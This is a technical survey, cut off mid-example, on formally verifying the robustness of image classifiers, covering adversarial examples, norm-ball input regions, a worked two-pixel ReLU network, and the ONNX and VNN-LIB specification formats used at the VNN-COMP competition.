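# Formal verification of image classifiers: input regions, specification formats, algorithms and results

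## Image classifiers, small perturbations and what a proof would say

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove mathematical statements about trained neural networks. In formal methods, which began with ordinary software and hardware, an engineer writes down a property, and a program called a verifier either proves it for every permitted input or produces an input that breaks it. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same when the pixels of a picture change slightly. Testing can confirm this only for the altered pictures somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every permitted alteration. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the task an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the latest account of the field's annual contest.

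### Pixels, scores and margins

A digital image is a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset for testing classifiers, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. These numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, form a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A slightly altered image corresponds to a nearby point.

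A classifier is a function f that gives an input x one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. If c is the correct class and j a rival, the margin against j is f_c(x) − f_j(x). The label is right when the margin is positive against every rival. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) append a layer to the network that does this subtraction, so a verifier only has to check the signs of the outputs. They count a tie as safe. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require the smallest margin to be strictly positive, which rules out ties.

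An image classifier turns pixels into scores through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants (together, an affine map), and each hidden layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) identifies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the most common choice. A neuron is active when its ReLU output is positive and inactive when the output is zero. The same description covers convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the image and shares its weights with other neurons, because they are also affine maps. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a single affine map, and verification would be trivial.

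### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) set up an optimisation problem to find the smallest change r that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image x, with every pixel of x + r kept between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser to find an approximate solution. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search produced a misclassified image that a person could hardly distinguish from the original. They called these images adversarial examples.

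Their MNIST results show that accuracy is a poor indicator of this weakness. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons classified all its training images correctly and misclassified only 1.64% of the test images. Yet adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (the root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

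Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed networks' vulnerability to small perturbations to their linear nature. For a single linear score w·x, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of pixels, this reduction can be large even when ε is small. Random noise moves some pixels in the direction that lowers the score and others in the direction that raises it, so most of its effect cancels. Theorists are still working out how general the weakness is; one answer is that most convolutional networks have it (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

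### Local robustness

The property that an adversarial example violates has a short formula. Take an image x₀ with label c and a region D of images around it, for instance all those in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount. The classifier is locally robust on D if

for all x in D and all classes j ≠ c: f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0.

"Local" means that the property covers only the neighbourhood of one given image. A statement about all natural images would be more useful, but nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that specifications usually approximate it by small regions around known images. The formula also doesn't require c to be the true label, so a network can be robust around x₀ even if it misclassifies x₀.

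Test accuracy is the share of a finite list of images that a network classifies correctly, so even a perfect score does not show how the network classifies the images in between. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network also cannot learn robustness from the data alone, because the "for all x" in the robustness property includes images outside the data set.

Negating the formula gives the definition of a counterexample, which is an image in D whose margin against some rival is zero or less. One such image refutes the property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The search for one is called an attack. A widely used attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers the margin and pulls them back when they leave D. A failed attack does not prove the property, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three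 Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, because a counterexample may lie where the search did not go. *SoundnessBench* (2024) collects verification problems whose networks were trained to hide planted counterexamples from PGD and from AutoAttack, another strong standard attack.

### A classifier with two pixels

A very small network makes the geometry visible. Let an image consist of two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0.4 and 0.6. The region is then a square around the uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5). The network has two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

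- d = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(d) and h2 = ReLU(d − 0.1)
- score A = 0.04 + h1 and score B = h2

At the centre of the square, d is 0, neither neuron is active, and class A wins by 0.04 to 0. The property to prove is that A wins everywhere in the square, meaning the margin 0.04 + h1 − h2 stays positive. Only the second neuron can lower the margin, because its output h2 is subtracted.

The first neuron switches between inactive and active along the line d = 0, and the second along the line d = 0.1. These parallel lines cut the square into three pieces. No neuron switches within a piece, so the margin is an affine function of the pixels there.

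| Piece | Share of the square | h1 | h2 | Margin A − B | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.1 | 3/8 | d | 0 | 0.04 + d | 0.04 |
| d ≥ 0.1 | 1/8 | d | d − 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The smallest margin anywhere is 0.04, so the property is true. The minimum on each piece is easy to find because an affine function on a polygon reaches its smallest value at a corner. In the middle strip, for example, the margin is 0.04 at the corners (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), and 0.14 at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.5). The second neuron does not break the property because it becomes active only after the first has added 0.1 to the score of A.

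Tripling one weight, so that score B = 3·h2, makes the property false. On the last piece the margin becomes 0.34 − 2d, which reaches zero at d = 0.17 and falls to −0.06 at the corner (0.6, 0.4). The images that lose label A fill a triangle covering about 1.1% of the square, and a hundred random samples would miss it roughly one time in three. An attack that follows the slope can also miss it. If the attack starts where d is between 0 and 0.1, the margin shrinks as d shrinks, so the attack moves away from the triangle and gets stuck on the flat half of the square at a margin of 0.04. The slope leads to a counterexample only from the last piece, which is an eighth of the square. Checking the margin at every corner of each piece always finds a counterexample.

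### Polytopes in higher dimensions

The same is true of every ReLU network. Huchette and colleagues define a linear region as the set of inputs that activate the same neurons throughout the network. On such a region the network is an affine function Tx + t, where T is the product of the layers' weight matrices with the rows for inactive neurons set to zero. The regions are polyhedra, which generalize polygons to higher dimensions. Their intersections with a bounded, flat-sided input region, such as the square, are polytopes. Because ReLU is continuous, the network's output does not jump at the boundaries between regions.

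Each neuron in the first layer has one flat boundary, the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. Boundaries from later layers bend wherever they cross an earlier one, because the input to a later neuron is a different affine function on either side. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons in two layers, where only seven of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of active and inactive neurons occur. In the two-pixel network, three of the four combinations occur, because the fourth would need d ≤ 0 and d > 0.1 at once.

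Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, is also piecewise linear. Vision transformers are not, because they contain smooth nonlinear operations that no finite set of affine pieces can reproduce exactly.

### Why listing the pieces fails for real networks

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) calls a ReLU neuron stable on an input region if it is active for all inputs in the region or inactive for all of them, and unstable otherwise. Only unstable neurons can add to the number of pieces. Both neurons of the two-pixel network are unstable on the square. If the pixels could only range from 0.46 to 0.54, d would stay between −0.08 and 0.08, so the second neuron would always be inactive and two pieces would remain.

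With U unstable ReLU neurons, there are up to 2^U combinations to examine (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), and each neuron that becomes stable halves this worst case. The number of pieces the input space can be divided into also depends on the number of pixels. In a plane, 1,000 lines produce at most 500,501 pieces, which a computer can easily list. Huchette and colleagues give the general limit for a single hidden layer of n neurons, which reaches 2^n when the input has at least n dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a layer of 1,000 neurons could divide its input space into 2^1000 pieces, a number with 302 digits.

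Trained networks may have far fewer pieces than that upper bound. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) cites experiments in which the number of pieces grew only polynomially with the number of neurons. But the degree of the polynomial was the input dimension, so growth can still be very fast with 3,072 inputs, and the same paper calls a full enumeration "wildly impractical". A verifier needs only the pieces that intersect the region D, and a small region intersects fewer of them than the whole space contains.

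How much this helps depends on how many neurons are stable, and in ordinary networks the share can be tiny. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that 5.8%, 1.2% and 0.1% of neurons were stable in three CIFAR-10 architectures after standard adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. The perturbation size was 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. A training method designed to keep neurons stable raised the shares to between 43% and 65%, which still leaves many unstable neurons in a large network. One CIFAR-10 network in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) has 32,768 neurons in its largest layer. The competition's problems range from aircraft controllers with 300 neurons to VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters.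 Even counting the pieces, without checking them, is intractable in general under standard assumptions, and Stargalla and colleagues prove this even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Sound, complete and relaxed

Verifiers for larger networks therefore have to avoid checking most pieces individually, and may lose soundness or completeness as a result. In the scheme of Szász and colleagues, a verifier answers true, false or unknown. It is sound if the property really holds whenever it answers true. It is complete if it answers true whenever the property really holds. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a program that always answers unknown is sound and one that always answers true is complete.

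Usage of "complete" varies. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack is complete, though not sound, if it reports that the property holds whenever it finds no counterexample. Brix and colleagues call attacks incomplete because they cannot prove anything. Under this stricter usage, which is more practical, a complete verifier always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Checking every piece is sound and complete in this sense, and is impractical only because it takes too long.

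Verifiers usually save time with a relaxation, which replaces an exact set or function with a larger, simpler one that contains it. If the margin is positive on the larger set, it is positive on the exact set too, so the method stays sound. A negative margin somewhere on the larger set is inconclusive, because that point may not correspond to any image. In the original two-pixel network, a relaxation that records only the separate ranges of h1 and h2 allows the pair h1 = 0, h2 = 0.1, which has a margin of −0.06 but which no image produces. A verifier that uses only this relaxation therefore has to return "unknown" for a true property. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of network decisions, attributes the same "don't know" state to bounds that are too loose. Complete verifiers resolve it by dividing the problem, for example into the cases where a chosen neuron is active and inactive,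 and relaxing each case again. They divide the problem down to single pieces only where the coarser bounds fail.

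## The input region: norm balls around an image

A robustness proof covers only the images in its region D, so its value depends on how well D matches the changes that matter. Most work on image classifiers uses a norm ball, the set of all images x whose difference δ = x − x₀ from a given image x₀ has a norm of at most ε. The norm measures the size of δ, and ε is the radius of the ball.

### Four measures of change

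The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L0 "norm" is the number of values that change, regardless of by how much. For colour images, *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts pixels instead, so a pixel counts once even if its red, green and blue values all change.

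The square in the two-pixel example is the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5). The L2 ball of the same radius is a disc inside that square, and the L1 ball is a diamond inside the disc. The L0 ball with a budget of one pixel is a cross whose arms reach 0 and 1, because L0 does not limit the size of a change.

The choice of norm can change whether a network is robust. The network with the tripled weight stops assigning label A once d = x1 − x2 reaches 0.17. On the square, d goes up to 0.2, so the property is false. On the disc, d reaches only 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141, and on the diamond only 0.1, so the network is robust on both. On the cross, the property is false again, for example at (1, 0.5), where d is 0.5.

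For a given radius, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball, and the gaps widen as the number of dimensions grows. At a corner of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, all 3,072 values have changed by 8/255. The corner's L2 distance from the centre is 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, about 55 times the radius. An L2 ball large enough to contain the whole L∞ ball would also contain images in which three values change from 0 to 1, since √3 ≈ 1.73.

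Researchers usually use a different radius for each norm, so a proof for one norm may not carry over to another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports that, at the radii it used, none of the adversarial examples from L1 attacks lay inside the L∞ ball, and none from L∞ attacks lay inside the L1 ball, even though most of the L1 ball's volume is inside the L∞ ball. The paper also examined networks trained to be provably robust in L∞ on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Attacks within an L2 ball rarely succeeded against these networks, but the verified upper bound on their error within that ball was above 99%.

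### The lowest linear score in a ball

Verifiers constantly need the lowest value that a linear score w·x takes on the region. In an L∞ ball the values change independently, so the worst case is the one behind adversarial examples: every value moves by ε against the sign of its weight, and each weight wᵢ costs the score ε|wᵢ|. In symbols,

min of w·x over the L∞ ball = w·x₀ − ε‖w‖₁.

The L1 norm of the weights appears because L1 is the dual norm of L∞. By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q times ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always attains this bound. The largest drop in the score over an Lp ball of radius ε is therefore exactly ε‖w‖_q. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this step to turn linear bounds on a neuron into numerical ones. For L0, Deng and colleagues compute the largest reduction each pixel can cause within its valid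 range and subtract the biggest ones.

| Region | What it limits | Shape with two pixels | Lowest value of w·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius ε | change in each value | square | w·x₀ − ε‖w‖₁ |
| L2, radius ε | straight-line distance | disc | w·x₀ − ε‖w‖₂ |
| L1, radius ε | total change | diamond | w·x₀ − ε × largest absolute weight |
| L0, budget k | number of changed pixels | cross (k = 1) | w·x₀ − the k largest single-pixel reductions |

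The first row also shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose each of 3,072 weights is either 0.01 or −0.01. At ε = 8/255, the worst change lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96. If every value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the standard deviation of the score is ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. With two values, the ratio would be only √2. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction.

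The formula is exact for a ReLU network only within one linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different pieces, and that a line in the adversarial direction crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper presents this as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Verifiers can still use the formula because they first find a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the region, then use the formula to minimise that function.

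### Choosing the radius

Radii for colour photographs are usually multiples of 1/255, because image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 1/255 lets each value change by one step, and 8/255 by up to eight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step, since the file discards them. Even a radius of one step leaves too many images to test. Each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image can go down, stay the same or go up, which allows up to 3^3072 storable images, a number with 1,466 digits. The ball also contains all the points between the steps, so a verifier may find a counterexample that no 8-bit file can store.

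MNIST digits tolerate larger radii because their pixels are nearly all black or white. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) considers an L∞ radius of about 0.1 safe for such images, meaning that no change of that size turns one digit into another. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, noting that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. At a radius of 0.5, no useful classifier can be robust. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the uniform grey image lies in the ball around every image, and a classifier can give it only one label.

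Benchmark designers often choose radii to make the problems hard enough to require a real search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, a 2025 paper on search order, lowered ε when a property turned out false and raised it when the property held, until the remaining problems met that condition. Such problems are good for comparing verifiers, but the share that a verifier solves does not measure how robust the networks are.

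The input region also has to exclude pixel values below 0 (black) or above 1 (white). Clipping an L∞ ball to valid values leaves a box, in which each value runs from max(0, x₀ᵢ − ε) to min(1, x₀ᵢ + ε). A black background pixel can only brighten, so clipping halves its range. A clipped L2 or L1 ball has a more complicated shape. The formulas in the table are still sound for these shapes, because they minimise over the larger, unclipped ball, but they may give a lower value than any valid image reaches.

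A radius is ambiguous unless its scale is given, because many networks take normalised inputs, (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a colour channel over the training images. Subtracting μ moves the ball without resizing it, and dividing by σ changes the radius to ε/σ. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. The pixel limits 0 and 1 become −μ/σ and (1 − μ)/σ. If the channels have different σ, the cube becomes a box with unequal sides. Goodfellow and colleagues give the smallest step of an 8-bit image as 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, compared with 0.0039 on the scale from 0 to 1.

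### Why boxes became standard

Researchers use the L∞ ball partly out of habit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues adopted it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) because recent work had treated it as a natural choice, and they left richer notions of visual similarity to future research. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still gives earlier practice as its reason for using L∞.

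Boxes are also easy to specify, because two numbers per pixel describe one and a specification file can list them directly. The description requires no knowledge of the task, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified geometric robustness* that this kind of region is not specific to any class of function. Because the pixel values vary independently, a verifier can use the formula above to compute the exact range of every neuron's input in the first layer, then pass these ranges to the next layer. The flat sides of a box can also be written as linear constraints, which many solvers require, unlike the curved surface of an L2 ball.

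The L2 ball has a geometric advantage because the largest radius at which x₀ stays robust is the straight-line distance from x₀ to the decision boundary, the set of points where the winning class ties with a rival. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats verification as finding the boundary point nearest to the image.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) uses hyper-rectangles as input regions. Each input has its own range, so the sides can differ in length, and the region need not surround any particular data point.

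### Changing only some pixels

A box can model a sticker at a known position by fixing every pixel outside the sticker at its original value and letting those inside range from 0 to 1. If the sticker can be anywhere, each position requires its own proof. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels fits into an MNIST image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so 576 boxes cover them all. If an attacker can choose any 25 pixels, not just a square, there are about 10^47 possible sets.

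The L0 ball models changes to a limited number of pixels anywhere in an image. Deng and colleagues count about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five pixels in a 28 × 28 image. The L0 ball is also not convex, so a point halfway between two of its images can lie outside it. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) notes that Lp balls with p ≥ 1 are convex, so bound propagation can describe them without losing precision. The paper's bounds for L0 balls made CoVerD, a complete L0 verifier, between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

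CoVerD and its predecessor Calzone reduce the number of cases by grouping pixels into larger blocks, chosen so that every set of five pixels lies inside at least one block. If the label stays the same however the pixels in a block change, it also stays the same for every set inside that block, so only blocks that fail this check need splitting. Deng and colleagues also allow regions in which some changed pixels lie outside the chosen block. With five pixels, their verifier proved 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier verifier.

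### The dispute over norm balls

If a CIFAR-10-sized image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the left changes 32 pixels from 0 to 1. A person sees the same picture, but the L∞ distance is 1.0. An L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every valid image, so a classifier that is robust on it must give all images the same label. The L2 norm is little better, because the shift changes 96 colour values by 1, a distance of √96 ≈ 9.8, and an L2 ball of that radius also contains every image made by replacing any 32 pixels of the original with arbitrary colours.

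*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the one-pixel shift to argue that Lp distance is a poor measure of how similar images look to people. Increasing the radius does not help, because the larger ball also contains images that look obviously different. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) adds that bounds over such a large ball are too loose to prove anything, so verifiers describe rotations and camera movement by angles and distances instead.

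Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that norm balls describe real attackers. They looked for a system that could be attacked only with changes invisible to people and found none. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They then tested an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for L∞ radius 0.3 and that nobody had broken within that radius. Altering background pixels while leaving the digit readable fooled the network on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six attempts.

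Later authors largely accept the point about perception. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) states that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Distances computed by neural networks match human judgement better in some respects, but the paper notes that they are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the norm ball "a threat model" (a statement of what an attacker may do), "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

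Defenders of norm balls present them as a minimal test of robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the Lp threat model "highly limited", but they consider it almost certain that a network which fails inside a norm ball will also fail under more realistic attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe Lp robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and a foundation for other kinds of robustness. In their view, nobody can formalise similarity of meaning, so researchers must use a precise substitute. The ball also lets researchers assign a label to a new image without asking a person.

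The minimal-requirement argument is convincing where an attacker can edit the image file. It is weaker for a camera in the street, because few attackers there can set every pixel separately, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. Gilmer and colleagues report that networks optimised for Lp balls did not seem to withstand other kinds of change, so robustness transfers poorly. The verification methods transfer much better. Durand and colleagues, for example, compute linear bounds on each pixel under camera movement and then pass them to the same kind of verifier that handles norm balls.

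### Images outside the proven balls

An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around one image fills at most one part in 10^3693 of the CIFAR-10 pixel space, and balls around all 10,000 test images together fill at most one part in 10^3689. Most of that space is noise that no camera produces, so these fractions understate how much of the space of realistic images the balls cover. Still, a new photograph will hardly ever fall inside one of the balls, because it would have to match a test image to within eight brightness steps in all 3,072 values.

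Network designers want networks to be robust in every "relevant" ball (*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025), and they use the balls around test images as a sample. If a verifier proves 60 out of 100 randomly chosen images robust, the share it could prove robust among new images from the same source is probably between 50% and 70%. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) extends this idea by combining verified balls with PAC bounds, which limit a network's error on unseen data with a stated probability. Neither the estimated share nor the PAC bound identifies which new images are safe.

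A system could instead run the verifier on each incoming image and decline to answer when no proof succeeds, an option that Mangal and colleagues discuss. But a proof can also hold for a wrong label. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label would pass every check. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the incoming image may already be an adversarial example and can still receive a proof.

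Global robustness extends the property to all pairs of images, so any two images within ε of each other must receive the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one. Abstention is necessary because a classifier with two labels has to switch between them somewhere, and images on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close. A globally robust classifier can still label images incorrectly. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack" in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. It worked against every defence they surveyed, because all of them misclassified some test images.

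## Specification formats: ONNX networks and VNN-LIB properties

A verifier needs the network, the input region and the condition on the scores in machine-readable files. At VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, the verifier receives an ONNX file containing the network, a VNN-LIB file stating the property, and a time limit. In 2020 the teams ran their own tools and reported the results. In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves and made both formats standard (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*).

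An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file stores a network's weights and a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, which pass tensors (arrays of numbers) to one another. The two-pixel network needs five operations: multiply, add, ReLU, multiply, add. Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and then export it to ONNX, so a proof applies to the exported network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified.

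VNN-LIB takes its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Unlike an SMT-LIB query, which contains the whole problem, a VNN-LIB query leaves the network in a separate file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this separation is deliberate, because it lets a verifier work on the same file that runs in deployment.

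### A property file for two pixels

The robustness property of the two-pixel network fits into a short file in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. Text after a semicolon is a comment.

```
; inputs: the two pixels
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)

; outputs: score A and score B
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

; the square around (0.5, 0.5)
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
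(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

; score A is at most score B
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= Y_0 Y_1)` means Y_0 ≤ Y_1. Names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y for its outputs, both numbered from zero. The ONNX file supplies the weights and the formula linking Y to X, so the property file contains neither. Whoever wrote the property file calculated the four bounds beforehand from the square's centre and the radius 0.1, which do not appear in the file.

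The last assertion is the opposite of what the user wants to prove. Together, the assertions describe a counterexample, an image in the square whose score for A is no higher than its score for B. The verifier answers "sat" (satisfiable) if such an image exists and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if none does, so "unsat" means the property is proven. The verifier can also give up or run out of time.

The convention of negating the property comes from logic. To prove that every x satisfying a condition P has an output satisfying a condition Q, it is enough to show that no x satisfies P while its output violates Q. The second form suits SMT solvers, which search for values that make formulas true. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to write "for all", so users must negate their properties by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues consider a weakness.

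For the original network the answer is unsat, since score A exceeds score B by at least 0.04 everywhere in the square. With the same property file and the ONNX file of the altered network, in which score B = 3·h2, the answer is sat. One counterexample is X_0 = 0.6 and X_1 = 0.4, which gives Y_0 = 0.24 and Y_1 = 0.30. A tool must return a counterexample with every sat answer, and the organisers check it by running it through the network.

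Small errors in the file can change its meaning. With `>=` in the last line, the file describes an image that A wins or ties, so the answer is sat, which the competition counts as a violation, although the network is robust. Swapping 0.4 and 0.6 in the bounds on X_0 is worse. No number is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so every network gets the verdict unsat and the property looks proven. Replacing `<=` with `<` in the last line makes ties safe, but according to Ladner and colleagues, the parser of Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, could not yet handle strict inequalities.

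### Nine rivals

With ten classes, any of nine rivals can break the property by catching up, so its negation is a disjunction, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. For an MNIST image of a 7, the output part of the file is:

```
(assert (or
  (>= Y_0 Y_7)
  (>= Y_1 Y_7)
  ; ... the same for Y_2 to Y_6 and for Y_8
  (>= Y_9 Y_7)))
```

An unsat verdict rules out all nine alternatives. If they were written as nine separate assertions, all nine would have to hold together, so they would describe an image for which no score is lower than the score for 7. An unsat verdict would then prove only that the score for 7 is always higher than at least one other score.

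For object detectors, negating the property can produce conditions joined by "and" rather than "or". The competition's version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects, produces five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in total. Its robustness property holds if at least one box still finds the object with enough confidence, so a counterexample must make every box fail.

VNN-LIB files for real images are long. An MNIST digit needs 1,568 bounds, two per pixel, and an input to the competition's VGG16 network needs 301,056. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness file for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes that runs to a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical definition fits on one line. Each file covers only one image, unless its author joins several boxes with "or". Covering the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take more than 61 million bounds.

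### The limits of version 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 never had a formal grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers accepted incompatible variants of the language. As late as 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP pointed entrants to two separate tools for reading it. Published descriptions of the format also differ. Roy and colleagues say that version 1.0 queries contained only assertions, and their sample has no declarations and writes X0 where the file above has X_0.

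Published descriptions of VNN-LIB 1.0 differ on which arithmetic it allowed. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as part of SMT-LIB's linear real arithmetic, which lets a formula add variables and multiply them by constants. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express. Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, which include multiplying two variables. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so none of these descriptions is clearly wrong. In practice, image benchmarks could rely on bounds, comparisons between scores, "and" and "or". These are enough to express an L∞ ball but not an L2 ball, which needs a sum of squares.

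A VNN-LIB query could refer to only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor, and could not mention hidden neurons. It also could not specify whether the verifier should treat numbers as exact real numbers or as the rounded numbers computers use, a difference that can invalidate a proof.

A related weakness is that ONNX lacks a formal semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation used a single sentence to describe the computation in convolution, the central operation of most image classifiers. The documentation also referred readers to other software for details of some operators. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but Roy and colleagues write that it had announced no release date as of 2026.

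### Building the property into the network

Benchmark authors got around the missing features by adding layers to the network, so that a simple condition on the new outputs expressed a complicated condition on the old ones. The simplest case is a layer that subtracts scores, like the one Szász and colleagues use. ReLU can also remove the disjunction over nine rivals, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Applying this formula eight times reduces the nine margins to the smallest one, and the file then needs only one assertion, that this output is at most zero.

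Ladner and colleagues describe more elaborate cases. One benchmark compares a neural controller that steers a taxiing aircraft with a linear approximation of it. Its property has the form

A·x + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + u,

where A and b define the approximation and l and u are the permitted errors. The input x appears on both sides of f(x), and the authors could not express this relation between inputs and outputs in VNN-LIB 1.0. They added a connection that copies the inputs to the output and then a linear layer that evaluates the formula. In a benchmark on power grids, the added part contains sines, cosines and squares, because it computes how far a predicted solution violates the physical constraints of the grid.

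The same technique can join two networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier can then no longer transfer bounds between two copies of the same network. The file the verifier checks also differs from the files that run in deployment. A mistake in an added layer changes the property being checked, and the VNN-LIB file doesn't show the mistake.

In its most extreme form, this approach moves the whole property into the network. DNNF, a tool in the 2021 competition, reduced other properties to robustness problems so that ordinary adversarial attacks could search for counterexamples. Agate combines the ONNX file and the property into a single model.

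### Version 2.0

Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues published its theory in May 2026. A query now starts with a version number and a declaration of each network, followed by the assertions. The declarations give names, number types and tensor shapes. A formal grammar defines which queries are valid.

Version 2.0 can compare two networks directly. Suppose that f is the original two-pixel network and g is the one with the tripled weight, and that each pixel and score is a separate input or output in the ONNX files. After the version line, the following query describes an image that f labels A and g does not:

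```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  x1 real [])
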